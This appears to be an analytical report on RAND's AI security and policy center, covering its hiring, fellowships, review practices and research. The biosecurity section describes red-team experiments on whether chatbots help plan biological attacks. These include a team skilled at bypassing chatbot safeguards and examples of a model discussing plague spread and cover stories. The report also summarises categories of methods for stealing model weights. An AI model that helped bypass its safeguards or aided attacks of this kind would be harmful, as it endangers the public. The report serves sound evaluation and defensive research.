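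RAND hired residents for one year and could renew them for up to three. It said the short term was meant "to create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". Residents could work part-time, for as little as 20 hours a week. RAND preferred them to work in its Washington office but would consider San Francisco, Boston, Pittsburgh, Santa Monica or remote work. Applicants had to propose a research project in under 300 words, explaining the question, the method, how many months it would take and the decision it might inform. RAND's clients had no part in choosing the question. Applicants also had to say what they were least sure about in their plan.

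A resident post suits an official between administrations or an engineer who wants a year in policy. The drawback is slower work, because a newcomer has to learn the subject, run a study and get the report through RAND's reviewers within a one-year term. A memo is easier to finish in that time than a major report.

The Meselson Center offered two-year positions, with a possible third year and help with US visas, to people who would study how to secure AI systems. RAND wanted engineers who had managed technical teams, and it preferred graduates of training courses for government hackers, such as the Computer Network Operations Development Program. A good engineer can learn how policy works in a few months, which is too little time for a policy analyst to learn to break into a well-defended network.

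More junior people could join as associates. RAND's *Technical AI Policy Associate* described a job building models and forecasts about AI chips, data centers and export controls, with a bachelor's degree as the minimum qualification. Other associates wrote code for TASP's tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. The posts are good for coding and data work that would be a poor use of a senior researcher's time, and they let the center try out young staff before promoting them.

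| Post | Term | Least experience accepted | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASP associate | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | Bachelor's degree | $47,100–$156,500 |
| TASP research scientist | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | Master's degree, or bachelor's and 1 year of work | $88,000–$145,200 |
| TASP policy resident | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | Doctorate, or master's and 3 years, or bachelor's and 5 | $115,400–$246,600 |
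| Meselson security resident | 2 years, renewable up to 3 | Same as TASP policy resident | $115,400–$246,600 |
| CAST policy resident, 2026 | 3 years, renewable | Same as TASP policy resident | $110,900–$183,300 |

The job titles don't reliably indicate pay. Another RAND advertisement said a "Technical Resident, Expert" could earn up to $246,600 as a policy resident but no more than $145,200 as a research scientist. Labels don't reliably show how long a job lasts, either. A recruitment site described the testing associates as "Regular" staff, though RAND was hiring them for a year.

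For all of these jobs, RAND preferred, but did not require, that candidates be able to get a security clearance. This let the center hire from a larger pool, including foreign researchers, who usually cannot get one. The center could do much of its work on companies and chips from open sources, but staff without clearances could not read the classified evidence on, for example, how states steal technology.

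By April 2026 RAND had changed the terms. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) offered a three-year appointment at CAST from the start. It also paid less, with the top of the lowest grade's salary range falling from $167,300 to $152,500. RAND gave no reason, but it may have decided that one year was too short, or found that it could attract people with job security instead of higher salaries.

### Turnover, narrow circles and ties to the companies

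Staff serve short terms, so turnover is certain, and it matters who leaves and what knowledge they take with them. Someone outside RAND can compare its staff pages a year apart, or check whether the people who wrote a report are still there when its subject comes up again. If every follow-up study has new authors, the center is probably losing what it learned.

The center's leadership changed quickly. RAND put Nevo in charge of the merged center and does not list Alstott among its leaders. Mitre was promoted out of the division on 12 January 2026, and Matan Chorev replaced him two months later. Chorev had joined RAND only in March 2025, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Still, Mitre stayed at RAND, Chorev had been his deputy, and Nevo had run one of the two original centers. Guerra moved from a fixed-term post to a leading one.

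Some departures are also part of the plan. A researcher who leaves for the US AI Safety Institute takes the center's knowledge to people who can use it. Counts of how many alumni went into government and how many to companies would be useful, and RAND could publish them without naming anyone.

Comparing biographies makes it easier to see how narrow the circle was. Besides sharing three government employers, Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the World Bank, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Guerra had also worked at the White House science office, and both she and Del Castello have held fellowships with the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organization that works on biological weapons. Such overlaps are common in a small field. It makes sense for a new president to choose a center director whose record he can judge, but people with the same training may miss the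 same things.

The interviews could narrow the pool of recruits further. Matheny told Schneider that he looked for kindness, and that for some roles on long-term issues RAND asked candidates about compassion for future generations. Concern for future people is central to effective altruism, so the question may have favored candidates from that movement, who would have had an answer ready, over an equally able Navy planner. But Matheny was describing interviews across RAND, and many of the documented recruits came from government, so the question can't have kept out everyone else.

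RAND also recruited in very different places. The clearance website carried its advertisement for a job testing AI models for biological risk, and the effective altruism movement's opportunities board listed its *AI Evaluations Research Associate* position. An outsider could judge whether this worked by looking at where new authors had been before. If most had come through the same few institutes and fellowships, open advertising would have made little difference.

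The third problem is dependence on the companies the center studies. A researcher who has worked for OpenAI may go easy on old colleagues, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to avoid offending the company. Judging by TASP's list of alumni, the second pressure seems more common. Matheny's role in overseeing Anthropic raises a similar question about the organization's leadership.

The companies also use the center's work. Nevo's research on guarding the data that make up a trained model set a standard that many frontier labs now follow, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), and his center has advised both the labs and the US government on building secure data centers. A policy center is supposed to have this kind of influence, and a study of security at AI companies would be much worse without the companies' help. But the center also has relationships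 to protect when it writes about them.

The signs in public records would be board seats, paid advisory work, and moves to a company soon after a researcher published something about it. Readers can find some of this in biographies, but the search is slow and unreliable. Chandra's page omits RAND, and McCauley's adjunct post is on the public record mainly because a hostile senator wrote about it. RAND could make this much easier to check by stating in each report which authors had worked for, advised or since joined a company the report discusses.

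## Running the fellowship program

RAND hired residents and associates as staff and expected useful work from them within a year. It ran the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship for people who still had to learn the field. Fellows received a stipend, researched a technology policy topic and had RAND experts as mentors.

The program started quickly. Open Philanthropy made its gift for the program in April 2023, and ERA's *2023 Mentors*, a list of advisers to another research fellowship, already describes Christopher Byrd as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND. Byrd had previously researched AI policy at the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He had also consulted for AI companies and taught middle school.

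### The terms and how they changed

The most detailed descriptions of the fellowship come from the effective altruism movement's opportunities board. According to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on the board in 2025, anyone from an undergraduate to a mid-career professional could apply. Fellowships normally lasted one year and could be extended by up to two more. Fellows could work full-time or part-time, remotely or from any RAND office. They did "in-depth, independent research" and could also join client-sponsored research for up to one day a week on average.

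By early 2026 the board had replaced this with a new listing, also titled *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. The usual term was now six months, though fellows could still renew for up to three years. Fellows in the United States received between $40,000 and $200,000, plus help with health and dental insurance. Pay in the United Kingdom depended on experience. The one-day limit on client work stayed the same.

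An AI system wrote the newer text, so its figures need some support from another source. *Students Can Earn Up to $40,000 Through Prestigious Policy Fellowship*, from the science careers newsletter That Black Chemist, gives the same fellowship length and stipend range and adds that the stipends are annual. The newsletter could have copied these details from the board, but it also reports that applications were open all year, which the board does not mention. RAND's own biographies confirm the fellowship's name but not its terms. The figures are probably right, though less certain than the salaries in RAND's job advertisements.

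Fellows also had to be able to get and keep a government security clearance. In practice, they needed to be US or UK citizens or to have lived in the UK for at least a year. RAND preferred, but did not require, that staff hired as residents and associates be eligible for a clearance.

RAND has not explained the difference. One likely reason is that it wanted to train people who would go on to work in government, where many national security jobs require a clearance. Another is that fellows might spend their client day on a defense project. Either way, the rule excluded many of the graduate students who know most about AI at American universities, because they are foreign.

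### What RAND took from its nuclear fellowship

RAND already had a fellowship much like this one. Since 2010 the Stanton Foundation has paid for scholars to spend a year at RAND studying nuclear security. Frank Stanton, who created the foundation, was president of CBS and chaired RAND's trustees in the 1960s. RAND describes both fellowships in nearly the same words, as independent research plus the chance to work on client-sponsored projects for up to one day a week.

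Under older terms, preserved in Drexel University's *Stanton Fellowship*, RAND expected fellows to spend about a quarter of their time on client work. It later made that work optional and limited it to a day a week, and the technology fellowship began under this looser rule.

| | Stanton fellowship | Technology fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Postdoctoral researchers, junior faculty and some doctoral students | Undergraduates to mid-career professionals |
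| Length | One year, starting in September | First one year, later six months, renewable up to three years |
| Hours and place | In residence in Santa Monica, Washington or Pittsburgh | Full-time or part-time, remote or in an office |
| Stipend | $75,000, $110,000 or $137,000, depending on career stage | $40,000 to $200,000 |
| Topic | Fellow's own project on nuclear security | Fellow's own project on technology and security |
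| Client work | Up to one day a week | Up to one day a week |
| Clearance | No requirement in the published terms | Must be able to get one |
| Selection | Yearly, by a committee that includes outside experts | Applications open all year |
| Places | Up to two a year | No published number |

The largest change was that the technology fellowship could take someone with no research record. The Stanton fellowship mostly supports trained scholars finishing work that is well under way. Of the 32 Stanton fellows RAND names from 2010 to the 2026–2027 year, 26 had doctorates and six were doctoral candidates. Doctoral students who apply must send at least three dissertation chapters that an adviser has approved.

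The stated aims also differ. RAND wants the Stanton program to produce "thought leaders on nuclear security issues", while the technology fellowship was for "policy analysts and implementors". An implementor might benefit more from spending six months on export controls and then taking a job in the Commerce Department than from writing a book.

RAND also gave up some useful parts of the older program. Outside experts help choose the Stanton fellows, which makes it harder for RAND to pick only people its own staff already know. RAND does not seem to have published who chose the technology fellows or by what criteria. Because applications were open all year, RAND may have judged people as they applied rather than against one another. Rolling admission suits people who leave government jobs partway through the year, but when a center already recruits from a few overlapping institutions, a yearly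 competition with outside judges would be an easy safeguard against favoring people its staff know.

### Who the fellows were

Ashley Lin became a fellow while finishing a bachelor's degree and working on a master's in security studies at Georgetown University. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*, she had already done research at CSET, the Special Competitive Studies Project (another technology policy group) and US Southern Command. At RAND she worked on AI, semiconductors and competition with China.

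In February 2025 Lin and Lennart Heim, who led the center's compute research, wrote a commentary for The Wire China, which RAND republished as *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported training a model about as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million, and some commentators concluded that American limits on chip exports had backfired. Lin and Heim argued that the limits had been badly drawn. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800 chip, which complied with the October 2022 rules but performed as well as the H100, which those rules banned. The Commerce Department noticed within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Lin and Heim thought the department was about to repeat the mistake with the H20, whose high memory bandwidth helps with running trained models. They also wanted the department's export control office to hire people who understood chip hardware.

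The dates support Lin and Heim's account of the gap in the rules. They are weaker support for the claim that better rules would have held DeepSeek back, since Lin and Heim say DeepSeek would have faced "greater difficulty" but not how much longer the training would have taken. The collaboration is still hard to fault as an example of mentoring, because a student worked with one of the few people who knew the subject thoroughly to write about a question that officials were arguing over that month.

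Lin then became strategic coordinator at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Georgetown University's *Ashley Lin*. Matheny and Alstott knew that office well. The fellowship was meant to start careers like this, but Lin had held three policy jobs before RAND and might have reached the White House without it.

Matt Chessen was a fellow much later in his career. He had been a diplomat and the deputy science and technology adviser to the secretary of state, where he led the State Department's AI strategy. As a fellow, he led RAND's initiatives on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Lawfare's *Matt Chessen*. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice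 depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who expected the first to develop it to gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

Chessen already knew how the State Department works. His fellowship was a quick way to bring in an experienced official and let him lead a project, which is close to what a resident post offered.

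Christian Chung had worked in the US intelligence community for more than ten years when he started a doctorate at Princeton. His 2025 profile at the Center for a New American Security, *Christian Chung*, lists him as a doctoral student, a RAND fellow, a Navy Reserve intelligence officer, a visiting fellow at a second defense think tank and an adjunct professor at Georgetown. At least some of these roles must have been part-time. At RAND he could study technology competition and the stability of relations between nuclear powers without leaving Princeton.

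Before joining RAND, Chung was a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank in Washington, where he studied how governments might oversee computing power. IAPS's *Christian Chung* mentions his Navy Reserve post but says he spent his decade in government as a "foreign affairs analyst", without naming the intelligence community. Neither biography mentions a RAND publication. He may have worked on client projects or on work that RAND did not release, or he may not have finished anything there.

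Marianne Lu's public record is even thinner. Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* is one sentence long and identifies her as a fellow at the center with a degree from Stanford. It doesn't mention her topic or any later job. Most junior fellows probably have similarly sparse public records, so the better-documented cases likely make the program seem more successful than it was.

Other fellows did technical work. According to MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, Kulp was working out how to secure AI data centers against the most capable attackers and was starting to build and test prototypes. He had also studied ways to build export controls into chips. He was pursuing a doctorate in AI at the same time. Lin and Chung also combined the fellowship with a degree, and a program that required full-time office work might have lost all three.

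### Fellows whom Horizon pays

Some fellows at RAND came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, rather than RAND's own program. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and places them in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, written when Horizon was a year old, lists RAND among the think tanks that host its fellows but does not give the number there.

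The Horizon Institute for Public Service chooses the fellows, gives them ten weeks of part-time remote training and helps them find a host. According to its *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon then pays their salary and benefits while the host directs all of their work. Horizon advertises salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

RAND has to provide only a desk and a supervisor's time for a Horizon fellow, who works on whatever RAND needs. RAND pays fellows in its own program a stipend, but they bring their own topics. Horizon fellows also have a wider choice of careers, because the same program could have sent them to a Senate committee. But RAND has to compete for them with hosts closer to political power, and it cannot decide whom Horizon admits.

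Horizon does little to reduce RAND's dependence on one donor, because its initial funder was also Open Philanthropy. If the foundation lost interest in training people for AI policy, RAND could lose both kinds of fellow at once.

### Choices for someone building a similar program

A six-month fellowship is long enough to find out whether a person can do the work, and it fits around a degree or a gap between government jobs. But it is very short for writing a major report that has to pass RAND's reviewers. A year, as in the Stanton program, gives a fellow a fair chance of publishing one. RAND seems to have moved toward short fellowships and long staff posts, since CAST now offers residents three years from the start. This makes sense if the fellowship is a trial for a staff job.

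One senior fellow's $200,000 stipend would pay for five junior fellows at $40,000. But the five would need much more supervision, and a new center is short of people who can supervise work on export controls. An experienced official like Chessen can lead a project immediately but has less left to learn. RAND took both senior and junior fellows, which let it accept whoever was good, but the title "Technology and Security Policy Fellow" means very little as a result, because a reader who sees it under an article cannot tell whether an undergraduate or a former senior diplomat wrote it.

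The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded center that works for the White House science office, made the opposite choice. Its fellowship accepts recent bachelor's graduates, requires no policy experience and excludes anyone with a doctorate, according to IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) Fellowship*. Supervisors there know roughly what each new fellow can do, and the institute can give all fellows the same training.

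IDA assigns its fellows their topics. They join research teams on tasks that come from federal policymakers, according to IDA's *What To Expect*. A beginner with an assigned topic has a reader waiting for the result and is less likely to waste six months on a bad question. But letting fellows choose their own topics is a cheap way to find questions that no client has asked. For fellows new to research, choosing from a short list of the center's questions would be a good compromise.

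The client day lets fellows see how an ordinary RAND study runs and meet researchers outside the center. One day a week is enough to work on a small part of a project but probably too little to be responsible for any of it. Since the day is optional, the fellows who most need to see how government uses research may skip it.

A stipend is easy to adjust for a student who can work only ten hours a week, and the center has no further obligation when the term ends. It is less attractive to someone with a mortgage, even with help toward insurance. Horizon's salaries start at almost twice the lowest RAND stipend. RAND could match them for experienced people, since the top of its range was slightly above the $190,000 that Horizon advertised, but its lowest stipends would mainly suit students and people with other income.

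The next group of IAPS fellows will begin with two weeks together in Washington. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, they can also discuss unfinished work in weekly sessions, and some can get money to help them change careers afterwards. IAPS lists RAND among the places its alumni have gone. RAND's own fellows, who could start at any time and work from home, had to rely much more on their individual mentors. A weekly session for all RAND fellows would partly fix this at almost no cost.

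### Judging the results

RAND does not seem to have published how many technology fellows it has had, who they were or what they did next. It gives more detail about smaller programs. It names every Stanton fellow by year, and it reported that it had 14 summer associates in 2026 and described each student's project. CAST's staff page names only the center's leaders, one of whom is in charge of talent.

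RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* lists alumni's employers, including the Commerce Department's export control office, which Lin and Heim wanted better staffed. The list does not separate former fellows from former staff.

Publications are the easiest result to check. Someone outside RAND could search its website for the title "Technology and Security Policy Fellow" and see who wrote what, but would miss fellows who published nothing. A fair measure should count everyone who started the fellowship, separate reports that passed RAND's review from commentaries, which are quicker to write, and consider whether a fellow was the main author or one of ten.

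Government service is closer to the program's purpose, but it is easy to misread as a measure of success. Chessen and Chung had long government careers before they came to RAND, so their return to government would be little evidence that RAND's training had an effect. Horizon reports that all of its alumni have gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate school. Nearly everyone who wins a competitive fellowship would do at least one of these anyway, so the figure is almost no evidence of Horizon's effect. A better test would compare what fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place are doing two or three years later. RAND has the names it would need for this comparison.

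Hiring fellows matters most to the center itself. If many fellows become residents or permanent researchers, the fellowship has worked as a long and fairly cheap interview. If none do, RAND has been training people for other employers, which may still be worth doing and would explain why a donor rather than a client pays for the program.

The fellowship appears to have survived the merger of October 2025. In the spring of 2026 the opportunities board listed *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, with the same terms and stipends as before and a new preference for people in San Francisco or Washington. An AI system wrote this listing too, but RAND's own *Site Map* also included a "Center on AI, Security, and Technology Fellowship" in August 2026. RAND must have added or renamed that entry after the merger.

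RAND has not made the fellowship easy to find, however. CAST's page advertises staff jobs and mentions students at RAND's graduate school, but not fellows. RAND's *Educational Opportunities* covers the summer, Stanton and military programs, but not this one. RAND may still be accepting fellows without advertising while it puts more effort into staff posts, or it may have stopped recruiting without updating the site map. A builder who wants good applicants from outside the usual circles should put the terms, the deadline and a list of past fellows on one public page.

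## Working with RAND's reviewers and defense researchers

Reports by the center's fellows and residents still had to pass RAND's review. RAND first issued its review standards in 1997 and has revised them four times, most recently in 2022. The rest of RAND had a stake in how strictly reviewers applied them, since a weak report on AI would carry RAND's name just as a study for the Army would.

### What reviewers check, and when

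The standards come under six headings: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. At the start of a project, a team has to define the study's scope and purpose and make sure the work is feasible and timely. During the study, it may have to change its question, data or methods when it learns something new. At the end, reviewers can ask whether the recommendations follow from the findings and whether the team has reported its assumptions, limits and funding.

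RAND uses "inclusion" largely to mean a range of views. Teams must consider the full spectrum of scientific and policy opinion and weigh each view by the evidence for it. This requirement is useful for a center whose leaders and donors broadly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

RAND has separate rules on conflicts of interest. According to its *Research Integrity*, RAND trains its staff to recognize conflicts, screens projects for them and requires disclosure. It aims to avoid both real and apparent conflicts.

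The appearance of a conflict of interest was hard to avoid in a small field. Matheny was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, until the end of 2023, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. That year he was also one of five authors of RAND's interim report on protecting AI models from theft, a subject of obvious interest to Anthropic. He is not an author of the final version, which thanks him and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. Both men knew the subject well, and their involvement doesn't show that anyone distorted a finding. But the report's funding statement is too vague for readers to tell that Karnofsky was so close to a major donor to RAND's AI work.

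RAND's public rules give less detail about what a sponsor may do with findings it dislikes. On its integrity page, RAND promises "policies to ensure intellectual independence" but does not explain them. Army sponsors can object to a draft when they check its accuracy. Matheny's statement that RAND owns the results is the clearest public account of the limits of a sponsor's rights.

RAND says it is equally committed to quality and objectivity however a project is funded, so peer review, conflict screening and disclosure should all apply to donor-funded work. The main difference is that this work has no government sponsor. That gives the researchers some freedom, but it also means that nobody who has to act on the result is responsible for telling them what they have misunderstood. Reviewers from other parts of RAND are the obvious people to do that instead.

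### Whether chatbots help plan a biological attack

RAND had long imagined enemies' plans in order to prepare for them. Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *RAND's Matheny on AI X-Risk and Bureaucracy*, call this a "tradition of methodological innovation in the shadow of catastrophe". When Mouton, Lucas and Guest began testing chatbots on biological attacks, they cited Herman Kahn, who had studied nuclear war at RAND in 1960, to argue that researchers should not avoid a danger because it is horrible to think about.

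The team published its design and some early examples in October 2023. RAND's 2023 newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* described a chatbot discussing how to spread plague and another conversation in which the team asked for a cover story to help it acquire a dangerous bacterium. RAND added that it did not yet know whether this was worse than what anyone could find online. Readers could easily remember the examples and miss that caveat, which is a good reason to be careful about publishing results before an experiment is finished.

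The final report, published in January 2024, included the comparison. The main experiment had 12 teams of three people, ideally a strategist, someone who knew biology and someone who knew chatbots. Mouton and colleagues wrote four fictional scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which the researchers called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. The researchers assigned teams at random. Each member could spend up to 80 hours and could not use the dark web, printed material or sources in other languages.

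Each team had to write an operation plan, a format from military planning. This made the test much harder than collecting alarming answers from a chatbot, because an answer mattered only if it improved the plan.

Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1, for unworkable, to 9, for flawless. The researchers multiplied each plan's average scores for biology and for operations and took the square root. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while a plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3. The rule fits the subject because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

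The scorers used the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War to pool expert judgment. They scored the plans separately before meeting for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it, followed by the one who had given the highest and then the others, and everyone scored the plan again. Discussion lowered the scores by more than half a point on average. These are the final scores for the main experiment:

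| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. The largest advantage for a chatbot was LLM A's 0.88 points on operations, which was not statistically significant either, and the same teams did half a point worse on biology. None of the plans was good enough for a real attacker to use.

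Three extra teams had different mixes of skills, and their results suggest that who was on a team mattered more than which tools it had. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last even though they had a chatbot. The third was very good at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, but only four experts scored its plan, without the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. The chat logs and the members' accounts suggested that they owed their score to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the chatbot.

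The experiment's main weakness is its small size. The researchers estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, or 360 people in the main experiment working up to 28,800 hours in total. Their published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The experiment might therefore well have missed a 0.8-point improvement in the plans from using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of the average score without one.

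The report's claim that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023 goes further than the scores support. The chat logs give it some support, since LLM A refused many detailed questions and several teams using LLM B had to spend time checking its answers. But a refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked, not that the model lacked the information, and the researchers did not test models without safeguards. They also tested only planning, not laboratory work.

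They acknowledged most of this, and wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its newsletter, where it told readers that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The review process seems to have been a better check on the report than on the publicity.

Most of the people behind the study came from the older parts of RAND. Mouton, an engineer with a doctorate in aeronautics, and Lucas, a political scientist, both had the kind of job title that RAND's departments use. Guest, who has a doctorate in social statistics, was an AI policy fellow. The report does not name their departments, but RAND's catalog shows that a defense program, the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, shares the credit. TASP contributed Alstott's oversight.

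The four peer reviewers were a co-director of RAND's computing center, an AI researcher at a social media company, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, and Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown. Three of them worked mainly outside RAND, though two of those were also RAND adjuncts. The group was strong for judging an experiment about terrorists and software, but apparently none was a biologist.

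They also missed an error. The report says that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database, or 0.0001 percent, used a biological weapon. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent, more than 100 times as high. The error does not affect the experiment, but it makes a rare event look much rarer in a passage that supports the main finding.

*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, publicized the result within the AI risk community. Its author wrote that it seemed important to spread a negative finding after sharing earlier claims that pointed the other way, and also noted how sensitive the results were to differences between teams.

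### What researchers found next

Later RAND work made testing cheaper. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes software that replaces slow, costly human experts in scoring the laboratory procedures a model writes. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. Models that reasoned better in general also scored higher.

That correlation is a reason not to rely on the 2023 result today. If biological knowledge rises with general ability, the much stronger models released since then should be more useful to an attacker, unless their safeguards have improved just as fast. But the software tests a narrower skill than the red teams needed. A model that can write a correct procedure may still not help much if the person using it can't carry it out, and the test doesn't compare a person using the model with a person using a search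 engine.

In 2024 a group that included RAND researchers warned about the danger in *Nature*. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. These tasks, which included keeping cells alive and separating them, were closer to what Mouton's teams had left out.

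RAND also held a workshop at which participants drafted ways to reduce the risk and worked out who would have to do what. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* refers to "growing concern" about the subject. By then RAND was studying how to respond to the risk as well as whether it existed. None of this work repeated the original experiment with newer models and more teams, which would have been the most direct check on its results.

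### How to stop someone stealing a model

While Mouton's team was studying misuse, another group at RAND studied how a company could protect its best models from theft. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, with nobody monitoring its use. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) announced the final report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, on 30 May 2024.

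Sella Nevo of the Meselson Center wrote the report with four RAND colleagues, including Alstott of TASP, and Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs. Unlike the biological study, it credits no older RAND department or program.

The recommendations came mainly from the 32 interviews. The team spoke to 14 senior company staff (eight of them in security), six national security officials, four independent experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, six security specialists from other industries and two experts on insider threats. The 18 who worked or had worked at a frontier company would know what the companies could realistically do, but they might also have shared the companies' view of how much was reasonable to ask.

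The team first sorted attackers into five categories by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. Each category has a matching security level, the protection needed to stop those attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals who take an easy opportunity | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
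| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 | One year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

RAND put insiders in the third category with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar level of investment. Insiders have much less money and expertise, but they already have access.

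The team then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are routine for hackers, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, an armed break-in and a military takeover. The team included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them testified that it had happened in secret.

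Experts estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each category of attacker. A defense belongs at the lowest level where the matching attacker scores above 1 for the method the defense blocks. For example, the experts gave the first three categories a 1 for planting a back door in the system that controls access and both categories of state attacker a 2, so defenses against that method start at level 4.

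This is a much looser relative of the Delphi method, with draft scores, rounds of comments and workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or verbal answers. The authors call the final scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Readers have to trust the authors' judgment about how to combine the answers, whereas in the biological study they can follow the arithmetic from the scores to the result.

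The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and generally agreed that insiders were a serious threat. They disagreed widely about states and about methods such as picking up signals that leak from equipment. Most accepted that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Agreement was therefore weakest where the stakes were highest, and the wording reflects this. A level 4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but a level 5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

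The report also gives inconsistent counts of the methods only states could use, with about a dozen in its overview and eight in a later chapter. The two passages may define the group slightly differently, but a company deciding whether to spend heavily on defense against states would want to know which number to use.

The authors did not intend the levels to be a standard, but they became one for many frontier companies, which is a strong result for a project that no government commissioned. The levels rest heavily on interviews with the companies' own current and former staff. That would be more worrying if the requirements were light, but Level 5 calls for supervised access for everyone and routine inspections of devices. The authors also concluded that adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

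RAND used two peer reviewers, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security and its own researcher Michael Vermeer. This pairing makes sense for a new center because an outsider is less likely to go easy on the team, and an insider knows RAND's standards. Using only specialists in AI security would have caught more technical mistakes, but many such specialists were probably among the 32 people the team had already interviewed.

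### Disagreement inside RAND

RAND's researchers disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and RAND made that disagreement public. In March 2024 it published *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, which gives highlights of a discussion among five of its experts.

Alstott was most worried about biological weapons, and said the return of smallpox kept him up at night. He argued that ignorance had been the main barrier to such attacks and that AI could remove it. He made these remarks two months after the final report by Mouton's team, which had clearly not changed his priorities.

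Benjamin Boudreaux feared a "slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change, that would weaken institutions and people's control over their own lives, rather than a single disaster. Jonathan Welburn's worst case was a world where the owners of capital held all the technology, wealth and power, though he thought humanity would eventually adjust. Edward Geist worried that machines would make human mistakes faster and in greater numbers. Nidhi Kalra was less concerned about AI than about climate change, nuclear war and inequality.

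Alstott was the only one of the five whose main fear was a sudden attack that could kill enormous numbers of people. The others' concerns were closer to the subjects RAND had studied for decades. The main question dividing them was whether AI mostly creates new dangers or mostly worsens existing ones. If Kalra is right, money spent on frontier AI would often do more good elsewhere at RAND. But waiting for clear evidence could be a terrible mistake if Alstott is right, because the first such evidence might be a pandemic.

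In 2025, Vermeer and two colleagues examined whether AI could cause human extinction. He wrote in Scientific American that they were skeptical of people who put a probability on it, so they tried "in very RAND-like fashion" to work out how it could happen. Some people in the AI risk community were unhappy with the answer. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that the team had treated nuclear war as survivable largely because a single nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone. A reader commented on the reply that RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could cause extinction. This dispute matters less for judging the center than the fact that Vermeer had reviewed the report on model weights a year earlier, which put a skeptic of AI extinction forecasts in a position to challenge the center's work.

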